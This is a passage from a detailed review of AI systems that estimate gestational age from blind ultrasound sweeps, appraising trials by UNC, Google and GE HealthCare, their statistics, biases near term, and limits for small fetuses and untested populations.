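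The size of the shift follows from two quantities. Suppose the images alone suggest an age of *x* weeks, with a bell-shaped uncertainty whose standard deviation is σ weeks. Suppose also that the number of training scans falls by a constant proportion each week, so that the number at age A is proportional to e^(−λA). Multiplying the two curves gives another bell curve with the same width, centred on the best estimate:

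estimate = x − λσ²

Some illustrative numbers show why the problem appears only late in pregnancy.

- At 39 weeks, say the number of scans falls by a third each week (λ = 0.41) and the images fix the age to within a standard deviation of 1.5 weeks. The shift is 0.41 × 2.25 = 0.9 weeks, so the estimate is about 6 days too low on average.
- At 24 weeks, say the number falls by 5% a week (λ = 0.05) and the standard deviation is 0.7 weeks. The shift is 0.05 × 0.49 = 0.025 weeks, or about four hours.

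A steep fall in the number of scans near term is hard to avoid because many women give birth before they can be scanned. In the 2024 trial, 187 of the 380 women still expected at the 37-to-40-week visit had delivered or had a stillbirth before it. UNC could recruit more women at term or give their scans extra weight in training. Either step would reduce λ but not σ, because late fetuses of the same age would still vary in size, so the estimates would remain imprecise.

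Butterfly's upper limit of 37 weeks prevents use after that point only if the user already knows roughly how far along the pregnancy is. A woman at 39 weeks whose pregnancy has not been reliably dated might get an estimate of 37 weeks, which looks like a valid result. An estimate close to the limit therefore does not rule out a pregnancy at term.

### Fetal size or signs of maturity

As a fetus matures, folds form on the surface of its brain, and new centres of bone appear near its knees. A network that had learned to use such signs could date a growth-restricted fetus correctly, whereas one that had learned to use only size would tend to underestimate its age, as biometry does.

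The sweeps contain information about fetal size. Global Health Labs trained a network much like its dating model to estimate the four standard measurements of the head, abdomen and femur from blind sweeps, then put them into Hadlock's formula for fetal weight, with an average error of 5%. UNC's research app, which is separate from the Butterfly tool, also reports fetal weight from the sweeps.

A network needs many scans to learn to extract size. In *Foundation Model-driven Key Anatomy Frame Selection for Blind-sweep Ultrasound Fetal Birth Weight*, Ou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimated birth weight from sweeps recorded within 48 hours before delivery. Their method had an average error of 161 g, compared with 184 g for doctors using Hadlock's formula. A UNC-style network trained on the same 609 examinations had an error of 310 g. Guessing the average weight for every baby would have given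 an error of about 320 g, since birth weights in the study had a standard deviation of 400 g. The UNC-style network had therefore learned very little from so few examples, whereas UNC had nearly ten times as many scans.

Many of the training labels were also based on fetal size. UNC dated some Zambian pregnancies from late scans, which assign a younger age to a smaller fetus. For those women, a network that relied on signs of maturity would have scored worse in training than one that copied the size-based date. The North Carolina data counter this bias toward size, because early dates do not depend on how the fetus grew later.

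The best argument that the model responds to maturity is that it does particularly well at 28 to 36 weeks, when, as Stringer and colleagues point out, healthy and unhealthy differences in fetal size start to emerge. In the 2024 trial, its average error in those weeks was about a day smaller than biometry's. But this could have other causes. The network averages over hundreds of frames, while a sonographer takes each measurement from one or two, so the network may simply measure size with less random error. Skewing estimates towards the more common ages also lowers the average error.

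If the tool and the sonographer both rely on fetal size, they should make similar errors on the same fetus. The FDA summary does not report results by fetal size, but it allows a rough check. For the 45 women scanned with the iQ+ at 28 to 37 weeks, the published limits of agreement imply that the tool's errors and biometry's errors each had a standard deviation of 9.5 days. If the errors were unrelated, the difference between the two estimates would have a standard deviation of about 13 days. It was only 5.7 days, which implies a correlation of about 0.8 between the errors.

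Part of this correlation comes from the reference date. The study took the true age from the reported LMP, and a wrong LMP makes both methods look wrong by the same amount. But LMP errors do not grow during pregnancy. Among the women scanned at 16 to 21 weeks, the standard deviation of biometry's error was only 4.5 days. Even if LMP errors caused all of this error, and were as common in the later group, removing their effect would still leave a correlation of nearly 0.8 at 28 to 37 weeks. With 45 women this is far from conclusive, but it suggests that the tool depends heavily on fetal size late in pregnancy.

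Google researchers looked at small fetuses more directly in *Development of a Machine Learning Model for Sonographic Assessment of Gestational Age* (2023). They used FAMLI data to train three models: one on standard images, one on the videos that sonographers record while finding those images, and one on both. All three beat biometry when the fetus was predicted to be small for its age, according to Radiology Business' *Google Health develops AI models for more accurate gestational age estimation*. This is encouraging, but the comparison may favour the models. If researchers identify small fetuses by their ultrasound measurements, they will include some that the sonographer happened to measure as too small, and biometry is bound to do badly on those. The models also used a sonographer's views rather than blind sweeps.

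No comparable result is available for the Butterfly tool. The 2024 trial enrolled a general obstetric population. Stringer and colleagues list hypertension and diabetes, which can both affect fetal growth, as topics for future research. The FDA summary reports the tool's errors by stage of pregnancy, site, body mass index and type of user, and only one of the 111 women it covers had diabetes.

A clinic would find this kind of error hard to notice. Suppose a fetus is 34 weeks old but is only the size of an average fetus at 31 weeks. A doctor with an early scan would see that it was far too small and would monitor it closely. If the tool estimates 31 weeks from its size, the same fetus looks average on a growth chart. Estimating its weight from the same sweeps would not reveal the error, because the weight would be normal for the mistaken age.

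A second scan might reveal the problem, since a growth-restricted fetus falls further behind. If it grows only two weeks' worth in three weeks, the second estimate will be about 7 days lower than expected. That difference is close to the tool's usual error at this stage, so a health worker could easily attribute it to chance.

UNC could settle much of the question with data it already has. Many North Carolina women had an early scan and came back for sweeps late in pregnancy. The researchers could compare the model's errors for these women's small, average and large fetuses, grouping them by birth weight so that ultrasound measurement errors don't affect the groups. If the model underestimates the age of small fetuses by about as much as biometry does, it is measuring size.

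## What the North Carolina and Zambia studies found

UNC has published two studies of the model's accuracy. In *AI Estimation of Gestational Age from Blind Ultrasound Sweeps in Low-Resource Settings* (2022), Pokaprakarn, Prieto and colleagues ran an early version on sweeps from the FAMLI project. For the 2024 trial, Stringer and colleagues built the model into Butterfly's app, gave it to novices, and compared the novices' results with those of sonographers who scanned the same women at the same visit. The Butterfly probes in these studies were the original iQ and the iQ+, not the newer iQ3.

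### The 2022 study

Pokaprakarn and colleagues tested the model on the 1,008 women they had kept out of training, using one randomly chosen scan from each. Each pregnancy had already been dated by an earlier scan or by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The researchers evaluated the model separately on the IVF pregnancies and on the women scanned by novices. The main test group was a random sample of the other women.

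| Test group | Women | Who recorded the sweeps | Model's MAE | Biometry's MAE | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 712, both countries | Sonographers | 3.9 days | 4.7 days | −0.8 (−1.1 to −0.5) |
| IVF | 47, North Carolina | Sonographers | 2.8 days | 3.6 days | −0.8 (−1.7 to 0.2) |
| Novice | 249, Zambia | Nurse-midwives with no ultrasound training | 4.9 days | 5.4 days | −0.6 (−1.3 to 0.1) |

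A negative difference favours the model. The 95% confidence interval is the range of true differences that fits the data reasonably well. If the interval includes zero, chance could explain the difference.

In the main group, the model was more accurate than biometry by just under a day. Its estimate was within 7 days of the reference date in 86% of women, compared with 77% for biometry. Most of the advantage came from scans at 28 weeks or later, where the difference was 1.3 days.

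This comparison may overstate the model's accuracy, because any consistent error in the training dates could also be present in the test dates. The IVF group does not have this problem because the clinic knows the embryo's age. In that group, the model's estimate was within 7 days for 45 of the 47 women, and the biometry estimate was within 7 days for 39. The gap in average error was as large as in the main group, which is reassuring, but with so few women it could be due to chance.

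The novice group is closest to how a clinic would use the tool. The midwives recorded their six sweeps with a Butterfly iQ, while sonographers did the biometry on commercial machines. The model's average error was slightly smaller than biometry's, though the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. Dating by last menstrual period (LMP) was far less accurate, with a mean absolute error of 17.4 days. The model's estimate was within two weeks of the reference date for 95% of the women, compared with 55% for LMP.

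The weak point is again the reference date, which in Lusaka often came from a late scan. If that scan made a small fetus look a week too young, biometry at a later visit could repeat the error and so appear exactly right. A model that relies on size would also appear more accurate than it is.

### How the 2024 trial worked

Stringer and colleagues avoided this problem by enrolling only women less than 14 weeks pregnant. A sonographer measured crown-rump length with a transvaginal probe, which gives a closer view of a small embryo than a probe on the abdomen. The researchers identified 951 women from clinic records who seemed eligible, and 471 of them agreed to take part. Enrolment closed in May 2023, when the 400th woman came for her first follow-up visit.

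Every woman had both kinds of scan, so the trial did not randomly divide women between the model and biometry. The random element was the timing, as the trial's registration, the University of North Carolina's *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Novel Machine Learning Algorithm to Estimate Gestational Age*, explains. A statistician who was not involved in running the study drew up a schedule of visits for each woman in advance, with one date in each of three periods:

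- 14 to 27 weeks, the main period. About 85% of women in low- and middle-income countries make their first antenatal visit by the end of it.
- 28 to 36 weeks. In Zambian records of more than 100,000 pregnancies, 97% of first visits had taken place by the end of this period.
- 37 to 40 weeks.

Choosing the scan dates at random spread the scans evenly across each period. If the clinics had chosen the dates, the visits might have clustered at 20 weeks, when gestational age is still fairly easy to estimate, and both methods would have seemed more accurate than they are.

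The novices were clinicians with no previous training in sonography. They had one day of instruction in using the software, positioning the woman, applying the gel, holding the probe, pressing with the right force, and performing the sweeps. They spent half of that day practising on patients while an experienced sonographer supervised.

At each visit, the novice recorded the sweeps first, without help from the sonographer. The software calculated an age but did not display it. The sonographer then measured the head, abdomen and femur twice each on a full-size General Electric machine and averaged the two sets. Neither knew the woman's reference date. This precaution matters more for the sonographer, who places the measuring points by hand and might unconsciously choose ones that fit the expected age.

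The researchers converted the measurements to gestational age with the INTERGROWTH-21st formula in Zambia and Hadlock's in North Carolina. Because the choice of formula can change an individual estimate by more than a week, they repeated the analysis twice, once with each formula for all the women. The conclusions did not change. This also makes it less likely that the model learned a large error from the INTERGROWTH-21st formula, which UNC had used to label the Zambian pregnancies in the training data. If it had, it should have done noticeably worse than biometry based on Hadlock's formula.

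### How an equivalence test works

The trial was meant to show that novices using the model were about as accurate as sonographers. An ordinary statistical test is badly suited to this because it measures evidence against the assumption that there is no difference. A small or careless study will often find no such evidence, so "no significant difference" may only mean that the researchers collected too little data.

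An equivalence test reverses the usual starting assumption that there is no difference. The researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant. The test then assumes that the true difference is at least that large, and the researchers can claim equivalence only if the data give them grounds to reject that assumption. Stringer and colleagues consulted experts in both countries and set a margin of 2 days in either direction for the difference between the two MAEs.

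The calculation for 14 to 27 weeks goes as follows.

- For each woman, take the size of the model's error and subtract the size of biometry's. If the model was 5 days too low and biometry 2 days too high, her score is 5 − 2 = +3.
- Average the scores. For the 399 women with both estimates, the model's MAE was 3.19 days and biometry's was 3.03, a difference of 0.16 days.
- Work out how much this average could vary by chance. The published interval implies a standard error of about 0.15 days, and 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.16 gives the 95% confidence interval, −0.14 to 0.45 days.
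- Compare the interval with the margin. All of it lies between −2 and +2, so the two methods count as equivalent.

Formally, this involves two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the model is 2 days worse than biometry and the other to rule out that it is 2 days better. The result is about 12 standard errors from the first limit and 14 from the second, so the model passed both easily.

The model passed so easily partly because the 2-day margin was generous, at two-thirds of biometry's own average error in this period. A model with an MAE of 4.7 days, 50% higher than the actual one, would still have just met the standard. With the same difference and spread of scores, a trial of 15 women would have been enough to pass. But 2 days is small compared with the 7 to 14 days by which a scan must differ from the LMP before American doctors change a due date at this stage.

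The interval is therefore more informative than the finding of equivalence. It suggests that, in women like these, the model's average error is at most about half a day larger than a sonographer's, which would have met a much stricter margin.

Errors in the reference date add to the measured error of both methods, so they could make the two look more alike than they are. Dating by crown-rump length is accurate to within 5 to 7 days, which corresponds to an MAE of at least 2 days. Independent errors combine roughly by their squares, so removing a 2-day error leaves √(3.19² − 2²) = 2.5 days for the model and √(3.03² − 2²) = 2.3 days for biometry. The gap is still only about 0.2 days.

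### Accuracy by stage of pregnancy

The trial compared the methods in the same way in the two later periods.

| | 14–27 weeks | 28–36 weeks | 37–40 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with both estimates | 399 | 359 | 175 |
| Model's MAE | 3.19 days | 6.07 days | 11.54 days |
| Biometry's MAE | 3.03 days | 7.12 days | 9.10 days |
| Difference (95% confidence interval) | 0.16 (−0.14 to 0.45) | −1.06 (−1.72 to −0.40) | 2.43 (1.19 to 3.68) |
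| Within 7 days: model, biometry | 90.7%, 92.5% | 64.4%, 57.1% | 28.0%, 46.3% |
| Within 14 days: model, biometry | 99.8%, 99.8% | 91.4%, 87.2% | 66.3%, 74.3% |

Between 14 and 27 weeks, the model was wrong by more than a week for about 37 women and biometry for about 30. Each was wrong by more than two weeks for one woman, a different woman in each case. The two methods can therefore disagree about a particular patient even though their average errors are equal. The sonographers also set a high standard. Their MAE of 3.0 days was lower than the 3.9 days that Benson and colleagues expect of biometry between 18 and 24 weeks, though the trial also included some earlier scans, which are easier to date.

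The model failed to produce an estimate in only one of the trial's 934 examinations, at a visit in the first period. The software made novices repeat poor sweeps, so this failure rate applies to a version with that check.

The interval for 28 to 36 weeks excludes zero, so the model's one-day advantage is probably real. But the researchers consider differences under 2 days unimportant, and the whole interval is within that limit, so the methods still count as equivalent. The 2022 study found a similar advantage late in pregnancy.

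*AI-enabled ultrasound revolutionizes gestational age estimation in low-resource settings* (2024), the UNC Institute for Global Health and Infectious Diseases' announcement of the trial, describes the model as equivalent to expert sonographers between 14 and 37 weeks. This is correct by the trial's definition, but both the model and the sonographers' biometry were much less accurate after 28 weeks, when the model was wrong by more than two weeks for about one woman in 12 and biometry for about one in eight. The widely quoted error of 3 days applies only before 28 weeks. Averaged over all visits before 37 weeks, the model's mean absolute error was about 4.6 days and biometry's was 5.0, close to the 4.9 and 5.4 days for the novice group in 2022.

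Stringer and colleagues call the results after 37 weeks inconclusive because the interval runs from 1.19 to 3.68 days, so the true difference could be above or below the 2-day margin. The data do show that the model was less accurate than biometry. Its estimates were wrong by more than two weeks for a third of the women.

### Differences between groups of women

Before the trial began, the researchers planned to analyze the results separately for each country and for women with a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or more. All these results are for 14 to 27 weeks of gestation.

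| Group | Women | Model's MAE minus biometry's (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Zambia | 199 | −0.18 days (−0.56 to 0.20) |
| North Carolina | 200 | 0.49 days (0.05 to 0.94) |
| BMI of 30 or more | 97 | 0.70 days (0.07 to 1.33) |

Stringer and colleagues describe the model's performance as consistent across these groups, and Medical Xpress' *AI-enabled device allows novices to accurately estimate gestational age* (2024) repeated the description. All three intervals are within the 2-day margin, but those for North Carolina and for higher BMI exclude zero, which suggests that biometry was slightly better in those women. The overall figures imply that the difference was almost exactly zero among the 302 women with a BMI under 30, so the model's small overall deficit came from those with a higher BMI.

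These may be the same effect, since the women in North Carolina had higher BMIs. Fat weakens the sound on its way to the fetus and back. A sonographer can respond by changing the angle or waiting for a better view, but a novice who cannot see the image follows the same path. The researchers did not adjust for multiple comparisons, so the evidence for a real effect is modest. Seven-tenths of a day would not matter much to a doctor, but the trend is a reason to be cautious about using the tool on women with a BMI over 40, whom the trial excluded.

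### Comparison with the last menstrual period and fundal height

In a clinic without a sonographer, the tool would replace estimates based on the last menstrual period (LMP) or a tape measurement of fundal height. Stringer and colleagues compared the model with both methods between 14 and 27 weeks of pregnancy.

The model's mean absolute error was less than half that of dating by last menstrual period or by fundal height. Among the 376 of 399 women who could recall their last period, the error was 3.20 days for the model and 7.44 days for dating by last period. Against fundal height, the errors were 3.18 and 7.06 days. That comparison left out four women because the novice could not feel the top of the uterus.

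The LMP's error was much larger in the 2022 study, at 17.4 days. A likely reason is that the two studies enrolled different women. All the women in the 2024 trial had come to a clinic before 14 weeks, when their last period was at most about three months ago, and half of them lived in North Carolina. The 2022 novice group was entirely in Zambia, where many women first attend at five or six months and have to remember a date much further back. The late reference scans in Lusaka explain little of the gap. Even if the dates from those scans were wrong by 6 days on average, removing that error would only lower the LMP's figure to about 16 days.

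The model's error grows as pregnancy advances, while the error in a recorded LMP stays the same, so the tool's advantage over the LMP shrinks. For women like those in the 2024 trial, the model's average error is a little over a day smaller than the LMP's at 28 to 36 weeks and about four days larger after 37 weeks. If a woman gave a clear LMP date early in pregnancy, a sweep at 34 weeks adds little. For a woman who first attends at 30 weeks with only a vague idea of the date, the 2022 result is the better guide, and the tool could reduce the dating error by more than 10 days.

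### Who the studies left out

The 2024 trial excluded women with twins, a known major fetal malformation or a BMI of 40 or more, and Butterfly's instructions for the marketed tool have similar exclusions. The trial could apply them reliably because a sonographer had already scanned every woman. A clinic without a sonographer is likely to use the tool on some types of pregnancy that UNC never tested.

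In *Even a Blind Squirrel…Estimating Gestational Age with AI*, a clinician's review of the trial, Hilbert (2024) raises the concern that novices may not recognise an abnormality and that the model could then give a badly wrong age. Hilbert would like to try the tool at rural sites but would hesitate to trust it when used by people with no ultrasound experience. The trial offers no evidence on this concern because it excluded pregnancies with known malformations. It does show that inexperience makes little difference to the estimate in a normal pregnancy.

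Few of the women had high-risk pregnancies, and some of the highest-risk pregnancies ended before the later visits. Between the first two visits, 19 women miscarried or gave birth preterm. That is too few to change the averages much, but the trial provides little evidence about women in preterm labour, who are among the patients for whom an accurate date matters most.

The trial used three clinics, two in Lusaka and one in Chapel Hill. The women were new to UNC, but the model had been trained on pregnancies from the same two cities. Fetal growth, body shape and clinical practice may differ elsewhere, so an unfamiliar population would be a harder test. The researchers say that more locations would make the findings easier to generalise. An outside auditor visited the sites every quarter to check that staff were following the protocol. Novices working in a busy clinic months after their training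 day might record worse sweeps.

### Funding and the response to the trial

The Gates Foundation paid for the 2024 trial and the model's development, and Butterfly donated the probes. According to Stringer and colleagues, neither organisation had any part in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. The article reports no conflicts of interest but discloses a patent on the model, for which UNC names three of the researchers as inventors. The Gates funding requires UNC to make the model available for free in low- and middle-income countries.

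UNC therefore had a stake in the outcome. The blinding, the random visit dates and the margin chosen in advance left the researchers less room to influence the result, even unintentionally. They also reported the poor results at term in full.

In an editorial published alongside the trial in the medical journal *JAMA*, Alexis Gimovsky, an obstetrician at Women & Infants Hospital of Rhode Island, and colleagues called such techniques "far from a silver bullet", according to AuntMinnie's *AI-powered ultrasound tool aids novices in obstetric imaging*. They accept that AI could advance obstetric care, but argue that ultrasound of any kind improves it only where there are also trained staff, basic medicines and equipment, and somewhere to refer women with complications. The UNC studies do not resolve this objection, because they measured how accurately pregnancies were dated, not what happened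 to the mothers and babies. In the 2024 trial, the software did not show the estimate to the novice who had made it.

Stringer told AuntMinnie that the team hopes better dating will lead to timely treatment and healthier mothers and babies. The researchers are also working on software to detect twins, assess the amniotic fluid and identify a fetus that is not head-down. The trial excluded twin pregnancies, among others, so with reliable twin detection a clinic could check for them using the same probe before relying on the estimated gestational age.

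## Results from other AI dating systems

UNC trained and tested its model on women from the same two cities, so its studies cannot show how well the method works elsewhere. Google and GE HealthCare, which makes ultrasound machines, have also built systems that estimate gestational age without measurements by a sonographer. Their results are only indirect evidence about the Butterfly tool, because the software and most of the probes are different. But similar accuracy in other cities would make it less likely that UNC's results depended on something specific to its own clinics.

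### Google's system

Google's first version was only a partly independent check. Google's researchers built their own network but trained it on the FAMLI recordings, and Stringer co-authored the resulting article, *A mobile-optimized artificial intelligence system for gestational age and fetal malpresentation assessment* (2022). The researchers trained the network only on sonographers' recordings and kept the novices' sweeps for testing. Sonographers did all the biometry on standard machines.

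| Who recorded the sweeps, and with what | Women | Model's MAE, six sweeps | Biometry's MAE | Difference (95% confidence interval) | Model's MAE, two sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonographers, standard machine | 406 | 3.8 days | 5.2 days | −1.4 (−1.8 to −0.9) | 4.0 days |
| Sonographers, Butterfly iQ | 104 | 3.3 days | 3.8 days | −0.6 (−1.3 to 0.1) | 3.5 days |
| Novices, standard machine | 112 | 4.4 days | 4.8 days | −0.4 (−1.3 to 0.5) | 4.5 days |
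| Novices, Butterfly iQ | 56 | 5.0 days | 4.7 days | 0.4 (−1.0 to 1.7) | 5.1 days |

The researchers used a non-inferiority test, a one-sided version of the equivalence test. The model passed if the data ruled out an average error more than 1 day larger than biometry's. The last row is closest to how a clinic would use the Butterfly tool. Its interval extends to 1.7 days, so its 56 women are too few for the model to pass on that row alone. The model did pass when the researchers combined all the Butterfly sweeps, from sonographers and novices.

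Using two sweeps instead of six increased the average error by only 0.1 to 0.2 days, though the other four may help when one of the first two is poor. With 10-second sweeps, using two would save 40 seconds of recording and leave novices fewer movements to learn.

Google then tried the system in two new cities. According to AuntMinnie's *AI ultrasound model accurately estimates gestational age*, Angelica Willis and colleagues at Google published the results in *JAMA Network Open* in July 2026. They started with a network trained on FAMLI data and adapted it with sweeps from 120 women in Chicago, using half for training and half for validation. They tested the adapted model on 385 women at 16 to 36 weeks, a range close to the Butterfly tool's.

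| | Chicago | Nairobi |
|---|---|---|
| Women tested | 192 | 193 |
| Operators, none with ultrasound experience | 2 | 3 |
| Training | Handout, verbal instructions and a brief demonstration | Six hours of hands-on training |
| Sweeps rejected | 7.9% | 1.8% |
| Model's MAE | 4.1 days | 4.3 days |

The model's overall mean absolute error was 4.2 days, compared with 4.5 days for standard clinical assessment. This result met the researchers' 1-day margin. The model's error was close to that of UNC's model, which averaged 4.6 days before 37 weeks in the 2024 trial.

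AuntMinnie reports the model's accuracy only after adaptation. Its accuracy before adaptation would be more useful to a clinic that buys finished software and cannot retrain it. If the unadapted model had an MAE of 4.5 days in Chicago, clinics could probably use such software as it comes, but if the MAE was 8 days, manufacturers might need new data for each new setting. Even then, the cost would be modest because they would need to recruit only about sixty women.

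The adaptation data included no women from Nairobi, yet the error there was only 0.2 days larger than in Chicago, so the model did not need local data from every city. It may still have needed data from a new probe. Scans of the Chicago women could have supplied that data for both sites if the operators used the same equipment. It is also unclear whether Butterfly's tool needs new data for the iQ3 probe.

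A higher rejection rate makes scans take longer. If each woman has six sweeps and rejections are independent, the chance that at least one sweep is rejected is 1 − 0.921⁶, or 39%, at the Chicago rate and 10% at the Nairobi rate. Rejections probably cluster in women who are hard to scan, so the real percentages would be lower. The extra training may well have contributed to the difference between the sites, but there were only five operators, and one careless person in Chicago could have had the same effect. Accuracy was nearly the same at both sites, perhaps because the software discarded the worst sweeps. With the marketed Butterfly tool, the user decides whether to repeat a sweep.

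Google has also considered users with even less preparation. Northwestern University's *Teaching AI to read fetal ultrasound* (2022) describes a plan for pregnant patients in Chicago to scan themselves with a handheld probe, with family members taking part. The patients would then have an ordinary clinical scan for comparison.

### A model trained on routine scans

UNC and Google used sweeps that staff had recorded for research, but Benson and colleagues at GE HealthCare used images that hospitals and imaging centres in Australia, India and the UK had stored during routine care. This gave them 78,531 pregnancies, far more than FAMLI had, and more reliable dates, all based on early crown-rump measurements. They left twins and fetuses with malformations in the training data so that both would appear at roughly their natural frequency.

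They tested the model on 36,762 images from 742 fetuses, about 50 images each.

| Weeks of pregnancy | Scans | Model's MAE | Biometry's MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–14 | 190 | 1.3 days | Not applicable, as crown-rump length set the reference date |
| 14–18 | 100 | 1.7 days | 3.4 days |
| 18–24 | 278 | 2.8 days | 3.6 days |
| 24–30 | 92 | 5.0 days | 6.1 days |
| 30–36 | 82 | 4.7 days | 5.7 days |

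The model was clearly more accurate than biometry from 14 to 24 weeks. After that, its error was about a day smaller, but the difference could be due to chance. The early figures are also better than UNC's, but the comparison is unfair to UNC because the model's images came from routine examinations, in which a trained person had already found the fetus and chosen which images to save. A novice moving a probe along a fixed path gets many poorer views.

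A second test, on 99 videos, came closer to a blind sweep. The researchers shuffled five-second clips to imitate a user who moves the probe without aiming for particular views. The MAE was 2.5 days at 10 to 14 weeks, 3.7 days at 14 to 27 weeks and 2.6 days at 27 to 34 weeks. The article's abstract reports an MAE under 3 days in every trimester, but the result for 14 to 27 weeks is above that, and the result for 27 to 34 weeks comes from only five scans.

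Estimates from scans by UNC's novices had a mean absolute error of 3.2 days at 14 to 27 weeks. GE's much larger training set has not yet produced an obvious advantage on video, though the women and ultrasound machines differed and 58 videos is a small sample. Benson and colleagues did not test the model on scans by novices, and they call for a study that does.

### Estimates with an uncertainty value

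For each image, the GE model estimates gestational age and the uncertainty of that estimate. The uncertainty is high if the image contains little useful information, for example because the probe is not pointing at the fetus, or if the image is unlike those in the training data.

The software uses these values to combine the frames of a video. It applies a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate as new measurements arrive. Suppose the running estimate is *p* days with variance *q* (the square of its standard deviation), and the next frame gives an age of μ days with variance σ². In its basic form, the filter makes three calculations:

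K = q ÷ (q + σ²)

new estimate = p + K × (μ − p)

new variance = (1 − K) × q

K is the weight given to the new frame. It is close to 1 if the frame is much more certain than the running estimate and close to 0 if it is much less certain.

- The first frame gives 170 days with a standard deviation of 10 days, so p = 170 and q = 100.
- The second is clearer and gives 180 days with a standard deviation of 5. K is 100 ÷ 125 = 0.8, so the estimate moves to 178 days and its standard deviation falls to 4.5.
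- The third shows mostly fluid and gives 150 days with a standard deviation of 20. K is 20 ÷ 420 = 0.05, so the estimate moves only to 176.7 days.

The attention step in the public rebuilds of UNC's network also gives poor frames less weight, but the estimate depends only on each frame's share of the total weight. A video with no good frames therefore still produces an age, and the shares alone do not show whether the video was any good. The filter keeps that information. The GE software can continue until its estimate is certain enough, which took a median of 24 seconds of video and less than a minute in 95% of cases.

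An uncertainty value would help a health worker decide what to do next. Suppose two women each get an estimate of 25 weeks, one from clear sweeps and the other from sweeps that barely show the fetus. If the software gave a margin of 8 days either way for the first and 20 for the second, the health worker could repeat the second scan or refer that woman to a sonographer. The Butterfly tool would show the same margin for both.

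In Google's 2022 study, the model gave each piece of video a confidence score, and estimates from higher-scoring pieces had smaller errors. The app could ask the user to repeat a sweep with a low score. Willis and colleagues recommend confidence measures to stop a system from giving a gestational age when the data are poor.

An uncertainty value can be too low. The basic filter treats each frame as independent evidence, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Combining a hundred frames, each with a standard deviation of 10 days, would give a standard deviation of about 1 day, even if they all showed the same misleading view. Software has to correct for this or it will understate its uncertainty. If a fetus is small for its age, clearer images may also only lower the uncertainty that a size-based model reports for the wrong date.

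### Dating at 11 to 13 weeks

The Butterfly tool starts at 16 weeks, after the best period for dating has passed. *Real‐time gestational‐age estimation at 11–13 weeks using artificial intelligence* (Eisenkolb, Wright and colleagues, 2026) tested the GE system earlier in pregnancy, on 285 women who came to King's College Hospital in London for a routine scan. Two sonographers independently measured each fetus's crown-rump length. A sonographer also used the AI system twice, moving the probe over the abdomen without stopping to find a standard view, until a tablet showed that the software had enough images.

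The system gave an estimate every time, usually in under half a minute. Its mean absolute error was 2.1 days, measured against the average of the two crown-rump measurements. That is much smaller than the 7-day difference at which American doctors change a due date at this stage, but the crown-rump measurements agreed more closely with each other.

Because each woman had repeated scans, the researchers could separate the sources of error. On average the system estimated 1.3 days too low, which the manufacturer could correct by adding a constant. The rest of the error had three parts:

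- **The woman or fetus.** Some pregnancies consistently looked older or younger to the model than their crown-rump length implied. The standard deviation was 1.6 days.
- **The individual scan.** Two scans of the same woman by the same operator differed, with a standard deviation of 1.4 days for each.
- **The operator.** Differences between operators added only 0.2 days.

Together the three parts come to √(1.6² + 1.4² + 0.2²), or about 2.2 days, which corresponds to an MAE of 1.8 days. Averaging two scans reduces only the second part and lowers the MAE to 1.6 days. Even an unlimited number of scans would leave an MAE of about 1.3 days. Getting the same answer from a repeat scan therefore rules out a bad sweep, but not an error that comes from the fetus.

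For crown-rump length, the corresponding MAE was 0.8 days. This understates the method's error because the calculation assumes that crown-rump length gives the right date on average for each fetus. The figure is therefore a measure of how closely sonographers agree. If a fetus is unusually short at 12 weeks, they will all agree on a date that is too late. IVF pregnancies could have provided a fair test of both methods, but Eisenkolb and colleagues excluded the 22 they had recruited.

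The small difference between operators also provides little evidence about novices, since all 32 people who used the system were certified sonographers. A larger study in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa should provide more. *Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system* (Swarray Deen, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to recruit 969 women at 13 health facilities. Midwives with one day of training will record six sweeps at 11 to 13 weeks and again in a randomly chosen week between 14 and 27. Sonographers will scan the same women, and their first crown-rump measurement will set the reference date.

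In the African study, both groups will use the same handheld GE probe. In UNC's 2024 trial, the sonographers used a full-size machine, so any difference between the machines could have affected the comparison. The African study will show more directly what the software and the midwives contribute. It also accepts twin pregnancies, which UNC excluded. The plan was to finish recruiting by the third quarter of 2026.

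The study is part of a programme to prevent pre-eclampsia, a high blood pressure disorder that causes an estimated 46,000 maternal deaths a year. WHO recommends low-dose aspirin for women at raised risk, ideally starting before 20 weeks, so the researchers will also check how well the system identifies women less than 20 weeks pregnant. A 4-day error hardly matters at 15 weeks, but at 19 weeks and 5 days it could wrongly date a woman as past 20 weeks.

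### Fetal position and twins

Other developers use the sweeps to look for some of the problems that the Butterfly tool does not report. Google's 2022 study included a second model to detect a fetus that is not head-down. It found 61 of 65 such cases and wrongly flagged about 3% of the others. The model worked as well on novices' sweeps as on sonographers', and it found all 21 cases in the novices' sweeps.

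These results would be useful for screening, but a health worker could not rely on them alone. According to the article, 3–4% of babies are in an abnormal position near term. At that rate, among 1,000 women, the model would find about 33 of 35 cases and wrongly flag about 26 women whose babies were head-down. Nearly half of its warnings would be false, though an ordinary scan could identify the false ones.

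Before using Butterfly's tool, the user must know that there is only one fetus. A model that Global Health Labs trained on FAMLI recordings detected about 90% of multiple pregnancies and correctly identified about 95% of single ones. If 15 women in 1,000 were carrying twins, it would miss one or two of them and wrongly flag about 53 others. The data included only 106 women with twins or triplets, and the developers set aside about a fifth for testing, so the detection rate is based on roughly 20 women.

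### The overall level of error

In the meta-analysis *Use of artificial intelligence for gestational age estimation*, Naz, Noorani and colleagues (2025) found 17 relevant studies in a June 2023 search and could combine the results of 10. The average error was 4.3 days for models that used still images and 2.55 days (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 5.23) for the four studies they classed as blind sweeps.

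The blind-sweep figure is a poor guide to what a clinic should expect. Its interval extends below zero, though an average absolute error cannot be negative, which suggests that the studies are too few and too different to combine. Naz and colleagues measured the differences between studies with I², the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain. It was 98% for still images and 100% for blind sweeps.

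One of the four studies reported an error of 0.05 weeks, or about eight hours. Healthy fetuses of the same age differ in size by much more than eight hours' growth, so the figure probably shows how closely the AI matched a sonographer's measurements of the same fetus. Including it lowers the average error. Another of the four appears to be Google's 2023 study, in which sonographers recorded the videos while looking for standard views. That study and UNC's 2022 study, also among the four, both used FAMLI data, so they are not independent.

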